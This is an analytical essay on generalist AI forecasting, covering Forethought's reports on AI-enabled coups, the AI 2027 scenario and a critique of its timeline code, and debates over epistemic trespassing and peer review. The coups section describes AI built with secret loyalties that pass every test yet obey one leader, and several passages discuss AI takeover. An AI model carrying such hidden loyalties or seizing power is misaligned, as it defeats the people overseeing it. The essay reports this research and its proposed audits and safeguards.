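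When they sum up the argument, MacAskill and Moorhouse also mistakenly put the conservative increase in research at ten billion-fold, although their table gives ten million-fold. That is still a thousand times the 10,000-fold increase they require, so the error doesn't affect their conclusion.

### Problems that can't wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against the view that only alignment matters. On that view, a misaligned superintelligent AI would take over and nothing else would matter, while an aligned one could solve every other problem for us.

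Their own list includes AI takeover, but also new weapons, extreme concentration of power, regimes that use AI to make their values permanent, the rights of digital minds, and claims to resources in space. It also includes competition that pushes people to hand over control, AI that misleads the public, how to share enormous wealth, and challenges nobody has thought of yet. They count something as a "grand challenge" if decisions about it could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. This low threshold partly explains the length of the list.

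MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing for some of these problems now. Nanotechnology, for example, will probably come late, and better AI will be available by then. Other problems could arrive too early to wait for better AI. A few people who already hold power could use fairly capable AI to seize the rest, and if they succeeded, they would control the superintelligence that came later.

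In other cases the opportunity to act disappears. At present the United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of having everything, so they could agree to share. Once one of them had won, the winner would have no reason to share. Space law may also be urgent, because MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements by around 2027, and the last important one has lasted nearly 60 years.

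Most of their proposals are modest, such as letting civil servants use the best AI models and agreeing in advance on what would count as the start of an intelligence explosion. More strangely, they also suggest that faster progress in algorithms now could make the explosion gentler, because AI would have fewer improvements left to find all at once. This is risky to recommend if one is unsure how close the explosion is.

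No two people could be experts in all of nuclear strategy, space law, robotics and the ethics of digital minds, and each subject gets only a few paragraphs or pages. MacAskill and Moorhouse based their claims about a new space treaty mostly on correspondence with senior international civil servants. They call for people with deep knowledge of each problem. The list is useful as a guide to where specialists should look, even if some of the entries are wrong.

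### Coups without soldiers

Soon afterwards, Davidson and two colleagues took up one of these problems. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, seize control of a country, including an established democracy.

At present even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and they can refuse to obey. Military robots and AI officials could be loyal to a single leader and make those people unnecessary. AI could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company might order its AI workforce to build a next generation that was secretly loyal to him. That generation would build the one after it the same way, until armies were using AI that passed every test but would follow his orders when he gave them. Finally, a few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it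 to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons.

To estimate how much help such a person might have, they divide the computing power that the largest AI company may own in 2030 (10^23 FLOP per second) by Carlsmith's range for the human brain (10^13 to 10^17). That gives between a million and ten billion AI workers. They think the higher figures are more plausible, but even a million tireless experts would be a great deal of help.

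Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies audit their models for secret loyalties, prevent even senior executives from bypassing security, and give several independent groups access to their best systems. They also recommend that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no single person can command enough of it to stage a coup.

Unlike Carlsmith, they don't give a probability. They also don't say how many leaders would want to seize power, a question political scientists and historians might have helped with. Forethought's careers page names four outside collaborators as examples, none of them a political scientist: the philosophers Toby Ord and Carlsmith, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and Eric Drexler, who is known for his work on nanotechnology.

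*Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, a November 2026 paper on how civilians might lose control of AI systems, draws on political science research. Naunihal Singh studied coups as coordination problems, in which military units are more likely to comply with plotters who appear to be in control and whom they expect others to support. This strengthens the argument about loyal robots, because a robot built to obey one man would do so regardless of who seemed to be winning.

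Other research in that literature suggests that democracies today more often decline because an elected leader gradually gathers power than because somebody stages a classic coup. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* therefore treats this kind of consolidation separately and calls it "probably more plausible". Davidson and colleagues do have a section on conventional coups and backsliding, and they warn that loyal AI officials could help a head of state censor the press and target opponents. But their title uses the word "coup", which encourages readers to look for one dramatic event.

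Political scientists have also studied counterbalancing, in which a ruler divides the armed forces so that no single part can take over. Buying military AI from several suppliers applies the same idea. According to *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, such a division helps only if no single coalition can block every way of recovering control. Three suppliers would give little protection if one official could give orders to all their robots. This is presumably why Davidson and colleagues also want to limit what any one person can command.

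Another dispute, among AI safety researchers, was about whether stopping human coups would also reduce the risk of an AI takeover. In *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong discussion of the report, one commenter argued that it would. Somebody who staged a coup with AI would have to trust the AI with power and would have few humans left to control it, so a misaligned system could easily keep the power. Davidson and colleagues had also noted that such a coup might succeed only until the AI turned on its leader. But if the AI did hand power to the leader as instructed, that would be some evidence that alignment was working.

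### Who used the work

Daniel Filan began his long interview with Davidson, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), by asking whether he should call the report a paper. Other researchers have treated it as one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the report's account of secret loyalties, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites several of Forethought's reports on AI progress.

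According to Forethought's *Donate* page, its staff advise people at leading AI companies on some of the risks Forethought has described, and its research led Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, to create a venture fund for AI safety. Its researchers have also contributed to the International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 people from 33 countries and several international bodies.

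The first item on the list is that 80,000 Hours named Forethought's research as one of the main influences on its new ranking of the world's problems, in which extreme concentration of power is second. This is real influence, since many people use the ranking to choose careers, but MacAskill also co-founded 80,000 Hours. Two of the testimonials on the same page come from Carlsmith and Daniel Kokotajlo, who did the same kind of work. The venture fund is better evidence that the ideas have spread, though it doesn't show that they are right.

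The subject has become more respectable. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) urges governments to treat preparation as an urgent priority "at the highest levels". It argues that preliminary evidence suggests AI could cause an intelligence explosion through better software alone, a more limited claim than MacAskill and Moorhouse make. Forethought's own researchers have moved towards more practical questions. In March 2026 MacAskill and Moorhouse published a set of concrete projects for preparing, and MacAskill and Davidson wrote about what character AI systems should have.

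### No decision-maker down the hall

Unlike Cotra at Open Philanthropy, researchers at Forethought usually have a colleague nearby who has thought about the same problem. One researcher who had worked independently before joining said her work had improved greatly.

Forethought has no one who needs the answer in the way Open Philanthropy needed a date from Cotra. Nobody there has to choose between preventing coups and preventing pandemics with a fixed budget, so Davidson and colleagues could establish that coups were a serious danger without estimating how likely they were.

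Forethought's researchers choose a question first and then look for someone to act on the answer. The founders originally meant to share ideas with experts rather than work directly with policymakers. They have since hired Stefan Torges to get the recommendations adopted, and he has worked on policy proposals and ways to audit AI for secret loyalties. The staff disagree about how much to think about impact. One worried that constantly asking what will have the most impact kills curiosity, but said others wanted to ask it more, because it is very easy to spend all one's time on interesting questions that don't matter.

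In mid-2026 Forethought was planning a pilot programme to recruit founders for new projects based on its research. Those founders would have budgets and deadlines, and would probably want more definite answers than the researchers have needed to give so far.

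## AI 2027: a small team's forecast in the form of a story

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that listed five staff members in 2025, published *AI 2027* in April of that year. The story follows an invented American company called OpenBrain as its AI gradually takes over AI research. It gives dates for nearly everything, whereas Forethought's report on coups didn't say when the danger it described might arrive or how likely it was.

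In early 2026 OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without help from AI. China steals a later model in February 2027. In March OpenBrain builds a "superhuman coder", which can do any programming task as well as the company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. It runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because adding more programmers brings diminishing returns. By the end of the year AI is better than every human at every task. The story then has two endings, depending on what governments do, and in one of them AI kills everyone.

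### How the team wrote it

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, worked on scenario planning at OpenAI until mid-2024. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published a forecast for 2022 to 2026 in which he predicted export controls on AI chips, $100 million training runs and models that reason step by step. He promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and founded the AI Futures Project to produce it.

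Eli Lifland, who, like Kokotajlo, had reviewed Carlsmith's report, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme. Thomas Larsen had done AI safety research and founded an advocacy group, and Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. Scott Alexander rewrote their text to make it more engaging. The team knew a good deal about forecasting and machine learning, but the story also had to cover espionage, chip smuggling and the decisions of China's leaders.

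They wrote the story one period at a time, beginning with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 four-hour tabletop exercises, in which groups of 8 to 14 people played through what happens after April 2027. Researchers from the leading AI companies, congressional staffers and journalists took part. AI Futures Project's *About Us* explains that the exercises start in April 2027 because it is the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction".

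More than 100 people commented on drafts. The acknowledgements include Ajeya Cotra, Holden Karnofsky, Joe Carlsmith, William MacAskill, Anton Korinek and Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of current AI. The team did not publish the reviewers' comments, whereas Open Philanthropy had published those of its own reviewers. The AI 2027 team offered the public $100 for each error found and at least $250 for changing its mind on an important forecast.

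Five research supplements support the story. According to a resource page from SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, Dean wrote the supplements on computing power and security, and Kokotajlo wrote the one on AI's goals. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic wrote the fourth, which forecasts when the superhuman coder will arrive. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote the fifth, on how quickly AI would improve after that.

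The team thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but its median dates were somewhat later, so the title is a little misleading. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the story's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Lifland thought one possibility was worth working out in detail even if it was unlikely. His own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, and Jurkovic's was 2028.

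### From 15 minutes to ten years

The forecast starts from work by METR, which gives software tasks to both people and AI. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In March 2025 the best public model had a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated that this figure was doubling every 4.5 months.

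If the doubling time stays the same, n doublings take 4.5 × n months. But Lifland and Jurkovic also gave a probability of 40–45% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

| Length of task, in working time | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months at a constant doubling time | Months if each doubling is 10% quicker |
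|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 day (8 hours) | 5 | 23 | 18 |
| 6 weeks (240 hours) | 9.9 | 45 | 29 |
| 1 year (2,000 hours) | 13 | 58 | 34 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 1,000 years | 22.9 | 103 | 41 |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | 45 |

The two curves barely differ at first, but they diverge enormously later because the last doublings on the accelerating curve take only a few weeks each. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten years on METR's tasks, which the constant curve reaches in 2031 and the accelerating curve in 2028. Jurkovic thought a horizon of six weeks was enough. Their requirements differ by a factor of more than 80, but this changes the date on the accelerating curve by only eight months.

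They expected acceleration because somebody who can do a one-month project needs few new skills to do a two-month one, while going from a one-day project to a two-day one may require more. They weren't sure this would apply to AI. METR's data also showed faster growth since 2024, though based on few data points.

They then added about four months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models internally than they release. They also assumed that AI would speed up the research along the way. They ran the calculation thousands of times with different inputs, and Lifland's median was August 2027, with an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039.

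Lifland put more weight on a second method. It starts when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which people had up to eight hours. It then adds the time needed to get from those tidy tasks to a programmer's real job. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates:

| What AI still needs | Lifland's median (months) | FutureSearch's median (months) |
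|---|---|---|
| A longer time horizon | 18 | 12.7 |
| Handling large, complex codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or clear feedback | 6 | 18.3 |
| Managing several connected projects | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 |

These are months of progress at the pace of 2024, so with help from AI the work would take less calendar time. The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland and 75 for FutureSearch. Lifland's result was December 2028, and FutureSearch's was 2032. Lifland and Jurkovic had data on time horizons and costs, but acknowledged estimating the other rows much less rigorously.

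### What titotal found in the code

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a very long piece on this one supplement. He says he is "certainly no expert" on AI, but he knew how to read a simulation, and the supplement's simulation was only about 300 lines long.

He mainly criticized the accelerating curve. It reaches infinity after 45 months whatever the starting horizon, and for 2030 the formula gives a meaningless complex number. Even with a starting horizon of a nanosecond and a required horizon of a trillion years, the curve would still predict a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

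David Roodman's model of economic growth also reaches infinity, and titotal accepted that such a curve might be a reasonable approximation over a short period. But he found almost no evidence for this particular curve. The 10% figure was one of the most important numbers in the model, yet it had no explanation and no range of uncertainty. He fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points, and both fitted well. By 2030, one reached infinity, while the other reached a time horizon of only a few months.

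Lifland replied to the nanosecond test that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lower the probability of acceleration. That is reasonable, but it means the forecast relied on a judgement that wasn't in the code.

Titotal next objected to how the forecast handled the help that AI gives to research. He ran the equation backwards and found it implied that AI progress was about two thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate of the effect of AI tools was 3–30%.

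He also found that a calculation described at length had no direct effect on the result. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores to predict when AI would match the best humans, but the simulation instead used dates that each forecaster had chosen. Lifland told him that the curve had "informed" those choices, but Jurkovic's most likely date fell well outside the curve's 80% range. Titotal accused the pair of leaving the dates out of the write-up, but apologised after finding them in a table.

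The published graph showed the latest AI model at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two earliest models, which would have made the fit look worse. The caption of a later version gave the reduction per doubling as 15%, but the forecasting model used 10%. Most seriously, the curve didn't come from the forecasting model. Alexander and Kokotajlo had nevertheless publicly compared new AI systems with the curve, as weak evidence for the forecast.

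### What the authors conceded

Lifland had checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared. He agreed to remove one argument for acceleration, which if anything pointed the other way. He also plotted real runs of the simulation and accepted that the graph didn't represent them. He had already revised both methods in May, after suggestions from another reader, Peter Johnson. The new versions moved his medians 18 and 15 months later, to February 2029 and March 2030. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns in research.

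He kept the approach. He considered the model the least bad one available and thought publishing it was useful because people like titotal could then attack it. Others took similar positions. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the substance of the critique but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* agrees with titotal about the faults but defends using such models anyway.

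In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a bug in how the model calculated AI's effect on the speed of research. For example, AI might make research 1.1 times as fast now and 8.5 times as fast once the superhuman coder exists. They had meant the extra speed to grow by a steady percentage, from 0.1 to 7.5, which would make research 1.87 times as fast at the halfway point. The code instead grew the whole multiplier by a steady percentage, which gives 3.06. The bug made the model's median about nine months too early.

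The bug also explains titotal's strange result about 2022. The multiplier can never fall below 1 when the intended formula is run backwards, but in the code it could. He attributed the result to the equation itself, and six months later the authors reported that the code had not used the equation they intended.

### The forecast moves away from 2027 and back

At the end of 2025 the team replaced both methods with a single model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did. Much of the difference came from expecting AI to help less before coding is fully automated.

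The forecasts then moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that time horizons were growing faster than they had expected. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model impressed him. His median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

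By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew which horizon corresponded to full automation, and people disagreed strongly about whether growth in time horizons would accelerate. Titotal had pressed the second point 14 months earlier. The team now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

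In February, team members Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July they had raised this figure to about 75%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. An earlier outside check of the mid-2025 predictions, *Checking in on AI-2027*, put progress only about a month behind.

| Prediction | AI 2027 | Outcome |
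|---|---|---|
| Best score on a standard coding test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth of time horizons, against a typical run of the model | 1 | 1.04 |
| Growth of time horizons, against the published graph | 1 | 0.66 |

As the last two rows show, the model had predicted time horizons almost perfectly, but anyone who trusted the mistaken graph would have concluded that AI was progressing a third slower than forecast. The team's worst prediction was about how much AI was helping researchers. It explained on its blog that it had overestimated this help at the start of 2025, before METR found that AI tools could slow programmers down.

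Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Respondents to an AI Digest survey predicted a score of 88% on the same coding test by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half, so *AI 2027* did better on that measure.

In November 2026 METR published an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been gaining points on a combined set of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as before. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed that about 80% of the extra speed now came from AI.

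Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore progressing 1.7 times as fast, which put it five months ahead of the original story. They all now expected an AI researcher better than the best humans to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

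Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive from the team's own model, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The December model had moved the dates back largely because it predicted less help from AI, and that prediction was its error. The corrections to the first model were justified, but on this point the original story turned out closer to METR's estimate than the more careful model that replaced it.

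Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the investigation, drew a similar conclusion from it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found evidence against the forecast in data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as those on the companies' real research tasks, and OpenAI's time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the story predicted.

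Both findings can be true, because most of METR's benchmarks have clear goals and answers a computer can check, and real research often doesn't. Lifland had allowed six months for AI to learn to work without such feedback, while FutureSearch had allowed 18. If Naam is right, that row of the table deserved much more attention than the shape of the curve.

### A million visitors and a few people who read the code

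Nearly a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, according to team figures quoted by titotal. The team gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI, and a YouTube video about the story later drew millions of views. Within two weeks, the legal and policy site Lawfare released a podcast, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025). The Star's column *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) described AI 2027 as "rigorously researched science fiction". By November 2026 the team's revisions were news in China, where 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo felt fear, sadness and anger about the new forecast.

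The people who found the serious errors were mostly readers who opened the code after publication, not the 100 or more people who had commented on drafts. One of these readers, titotal, did it in his spare time. He had meant to ignore the forecast and wait for it to fail, but changed his mind because it kept spreading. The faulty graph stayed on the website until it was replaced in December 2025, about six months after Lifland had agreed that it was unrepresentative.

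The errors were important because moving the median from 2028 to the early 2030s matters to a government deciding what to do this year. But 2027 was still a serious possibility after the May corrections. It was the most likely year in one method and tied with 2028 in the other.

The return to 2027 does not vindicate the original curve either, because the new forecast relies mainly on METR's investigation. Lifland and colleagues now use the forecast to argue for an urgent pause or slowdown in AI development. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot check this forecast as titotal could check the first one, by downloading the code.

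## Does a generalist know enough? The general argument and the evidence

Titotal, a physicist who claims no expertise in AI, found faults in AI 2027's timeline model. The forecasters he criticised knew a lot about AI, but their scenario also had to cover espionage and Chinese politics. A rule that only specialists may judge a question would have disqualified both him and the forecasters.

The general argument against generalists is that they make mistakes that are hard to catch. A report on the future of AI is a chain of steps from several fields, and its author will usually go wrong in the field they know least, where they are also least likely to notice. Reading more may not help, because it takes some knowledge of a field to tell which of its papers matter. Most readers know even less, so they judge the report by the parts they understand. A foundation can then plan its spending around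 a date or probability that depends on a step any specialist would have rejected.

### Epistemic trespassing

Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018) counts people as experts in a field if they have enough of its evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. An epistemic trespasser is an expert in one field who passes judgement in another where they don't meet that standard. The chemist Linus Pauling, for example, won two Nobel Prizes and later announced that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. When researchers ran studies and found no such effects, he accused the medical establishment of fraud.

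Pauling strayed into a field that was clearly someone else's. Ballantyne thinks people trespass more often, and less visibly, on "hybridized" questions, which need evidence or skills from several fields. For example, palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study what wiped out the dinosaurs. Almost every question that generalist researchers take on is hybridized.

A generalist may lack another field's evidence, its skills, or both. Cotra mainly lacked evidence, since she could follow a paper on algorithmic progress but had hardly any to read. Davidson had read the growth models and could do the algebra, but he lacked economists' judgement about why poor countries stay poor. Carlsmith, a philosopher writing about the brain, had to rely on neuroscientists for both evidence and judgement.

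Ballantyne argues that people who realise they are trespassing on another field have reason to be less confident, unless they have a defence. One defence is that the other field has nothing useful to offer, which is why he feels free to ignore astrologers. But outsiders are poor judges of this. Many philosophers outside his own speciality have told him that one of its best-known problems was "a complete waste of time". Another defence is that their own field's evidence settles the matter, but then it would be odd for people to still disagree about it.

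Generalists mostly rely on a different defence, that good reasoning carries over from one subject to another. Employers who hire for judgement instead of credentials are betting on it. Psychologists have studied this kind of transfer for over a century, and many of them are pessimistic about transfer between very different subjects. Brazilian children who did sums easily while selling peanuts in the street couldn't do similar ones on paper at school. When researchers told pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters gave a number. One boy explained that he had only needed to add. (The critic who mocked Cotra's estimate of the computation done by nematodes was accusing her of much the same thing.)

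The most relevant experiment had a more mixed result. Samuel Wineburg gave historians and high school students contradictory documents about a battle in the American Revolution. Historians who worked on other countries and periods did better than the students, because they asked who had written each document and why, but they did worse than the specialists in American history.

Ballantyne's practical test is a track record in the new field. A classical pianist who claims to play bebop should be asked to play some. Titotal passes more easily than most, because a 300-line simulation is much the same in physics as in AI forecasting. Someone who writes a long report about 2050 can't pass until it's too late to matter.

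Ballantyne relies on the Dunning-Kruger effect to argue that trespassers may not see the problem. People need the same knowledge to recognise a correct answer as to produce one, so those who lack it tend not to know that they lack it. This fits Davidson, who moved into development economics without noticing. It fits Cotra less well, since she knew she had neglected algorithmic progress and only misjudged how much it mattered.

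Ballantyne objects to holding confident opinions about another field, but not to investigating it. He lets experts make conditional claims, such as "if the neuroscientists are right about this, then that follows". He suspects that "we must trespass to answer most important questions", and concludes that nobody should do it alone. A colleague from the other field can check whether an answer sounds right. But he admits that a non-specialist may struggle to tell whether the colleague is representative of that field, which is a problem for anyone choosing reviewers.

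In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, on his blog Noahpinion, the economics blogger Noah Smith criticized the essay as an argument that people should "stay in their intellectual lane". That's unfair to the essay's ending, but he asks a good question about who gets to draw the boundaries. If AI timelines are a question for machine learning researchers, the best answer available in 2020 was their median survey forecast of 2062.

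In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley take a position in between. They think trespassers have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers think, but must also know how and to whom to defer. Deferring, for them, means taking experts' opinions and the shape of their debates very seriously. Davidson met this standard when he wrote to Pietro Peretto to ask whether he had understood Peretto's growth model. The standard is harder to meet in a subject where experts' estimates differ by a factor of a million.

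### Reports that no referee can reject

David Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate of all Carlsmith's reviewers, complains that much of the influential work on AI risk appears on blogs, podcasts and forums instead of in peer-reviewed journals. A journal editor sends each paper to at least two anonymous specialists, who can demand changes or recommend rejection. Comments on a blog or forum post come after publication from whoever is interested, and many of the commenters already share the author's outlook.

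Thorstad gives Open Philanthropy as an example of an organisation that does better but still falls short. The foundation chose and paid the reviewers, told report authors who the reviewers were, and often published the reviews. Thorstad thinks that reviewers who hope to stay on good terms with a rich foundation will be lenient with its staff. The reviewers also had no power to stop a report, and he had never heard of the foundation scrapping one after bad reviews. More recently, he has asked what an organisation that commissions reviews would do if they were negative.

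He also gives the example of Conjecture, an AI safety company whose critics thought its published research, taken together, would not make one workshop paper. They wanted it to set up at least an internal review process. Conjecture called the critique a hit piece. But that case concerns technical research, where it's much clearer what competent work looks like than in forecasting the 2050s.

*Luke Kemp and I just published a paper* makes a similar point about the field's basic ideas. It says that researchers on existential risk adopted differential technological development (speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones) with almost no peer-reviewed work behind it, while colleagues demanded an extraordinary standard of proof from the writer's own paper, which criticised the field. If that's accurate, informal review can be very strict, but about the wrong papers.

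It is unclear how much journals would have helped. Thorstad cites a survey in which 93% of researchers disagreed that peer review is unnecessary. He also cites Li and Agha, who found that projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health produced more publications and citations if they had better review scores. Card and DellaVigna found a similar pattern for papers submitted to four leading economics journals. These results show that referees can recognise work that other academics will cite. They are much weaker evidence that referees catch wrong numbers, and Cotra's report was already widely cited.

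The public reviews also suggest that reviewers don't hold back. Vollrath gave explosive growth almost no chance, and Thorstad did the same for the catastrophe Carlsmith describes. But one economist refused to let the foundation publish a review of Carlsmith's report, and nobody can know how many other reviewers softened theirs.

Solicited review has some advantages over journal review. A journal would have sent Davidson's report to a few economists who would probably have agreed on what an economics paper should contain. Open Philanthropy published eight reviews of it, so readers could see that the reviewers disagreed with each other as well as with him. Open Philanthropy told Carlsmith's reviewers that he was happy to answer questions, which anonymous referees can't easily ask. It also wanted rough probabilities from them, because people who disagree widely can still use the same word, such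 as "plausible".

A referee with the power to reject the report might well have made Davidson delete his 30% figure, and the funder would not have got the number it commissioned the report for. But nobody at the foundation insisted that he study bottlenecks properly before publishing, and such a referee might have.

The openness is genuine, but the employer still chooses the reviewers and can leave out a whole discipline without meaning to. Carlsmith's public reviewers, for instance, included no specialist in how states respond to disasters. *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review* (2026) proposes that effective altruism organisations routinely pay for outside review. That would bring in more specialists, but the organisation would still choose them unless it gave that job to someone else.

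### Questions that belong to no field

Generalists can reply that everyone who works on these questions trespasses, since no university department specializes in AI timelines. Economists who forecast AI are trespassing on machine learning, and machine learning researchers do the same to economics when they forecast growth. Specialists can stay within their own field only by making the conditional claims that Ballantyne allows. Economists do this when they work out what happens to growth if machines can do all human work, but the funder wants to know whether machines will be able to.

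This is true, and it's a good reason not to wait for the right kind of expert, but it's a weaker excuse than it seems. If everyone is working outside their expertise, everyone should be less confident, including the generalist. And a question that no field covers usually contains smaller questions that experts do study, which an author can look for. Nobody specialises in when AI will transform the economy, for example, but it is possible to measure how quickly algorithms improve, as Erdil and Besiroglu did two years after Cotra's draft.

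Generalists can also point to their candour. Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith told readers how confident they were in each step and said when a step rested on little work. That is close to the modesty Ballantyne asks for, and few journal articles are as frank.

Davidson admitted that he had barely researched unforeseen bottlenecks, but he still multiplied his 25% estimate for them into his final figure. A reader who distrusts that estimate has to replace it with another, and usually knows less about the subject than Davidson did, so most people will keep his figure or ignore the whole calculation.

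An author who is missing something important will probably also misjudge how confident to be. Cotra's readers could have trusted her median no more than she advised and still been badly surprised.

### Specialists against superforecasters

Individual cases can't settle this question. A better test is to ask a group of specialists and a group of generalists the same questions and see who does better. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, did something close to this in 2022.

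The economist Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, how he and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who pioneered research on superforecasters, came to survey people about these risks. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had published a table of his own estimates of the risks to humanity, and people kept citing it, although he was one person without deep knowledge of every subject in it. Karger and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of such estimates and couldn't find one. They spent about six months writing definitions for their own, including three pages defining a catastrophe caused by AI.

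In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 specialists and superforecasters answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they deliberated in four stages, with incentives to predict accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the main results, and a commenter adds the figures for nuclear war.

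| By 2100 | Median specialist | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Humanity goes extinct | 6% | 1% |
| Humanity goes extinct through nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

In percentage points, the two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. But the specialists' figure for nuclear extinction was more than seven times the superforecasters', so the pattern isn't limited to AI. Specialists may have learned that the danger they study is worse than it looks, or they may have chosen to study it because it already frightened them. The second explanation gets some support from the fact that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, since few people are experts on all three.

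The specialists weren't a typical sample either. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter noted that 51% of the specialists and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, and suspected that the specialists who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

Four months of argument changed very few participants' minds, even though they could earn money for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this makes sense if participants were looking for evidence that they were right, on questions where nobody could soon prove them wrong. Some participants gave more mundane reasons. One, who had a dozen teammates with mostly anonymous usernames, had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for a reply,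 by which time they had forgotten the details.

Karger and his colleagues then gave a smaller group much more time. They recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Each participant spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The worried group put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The researchers looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two sides together, but the best one they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

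Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant domains, so they largely agreed about what the technology would eventually do. Karger suspects that part of the difference lies in how fragile people think the world is. Similarly, the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises disagreed with him about what would follow a disaster, and a course in machine learning wouldn't settle either question.

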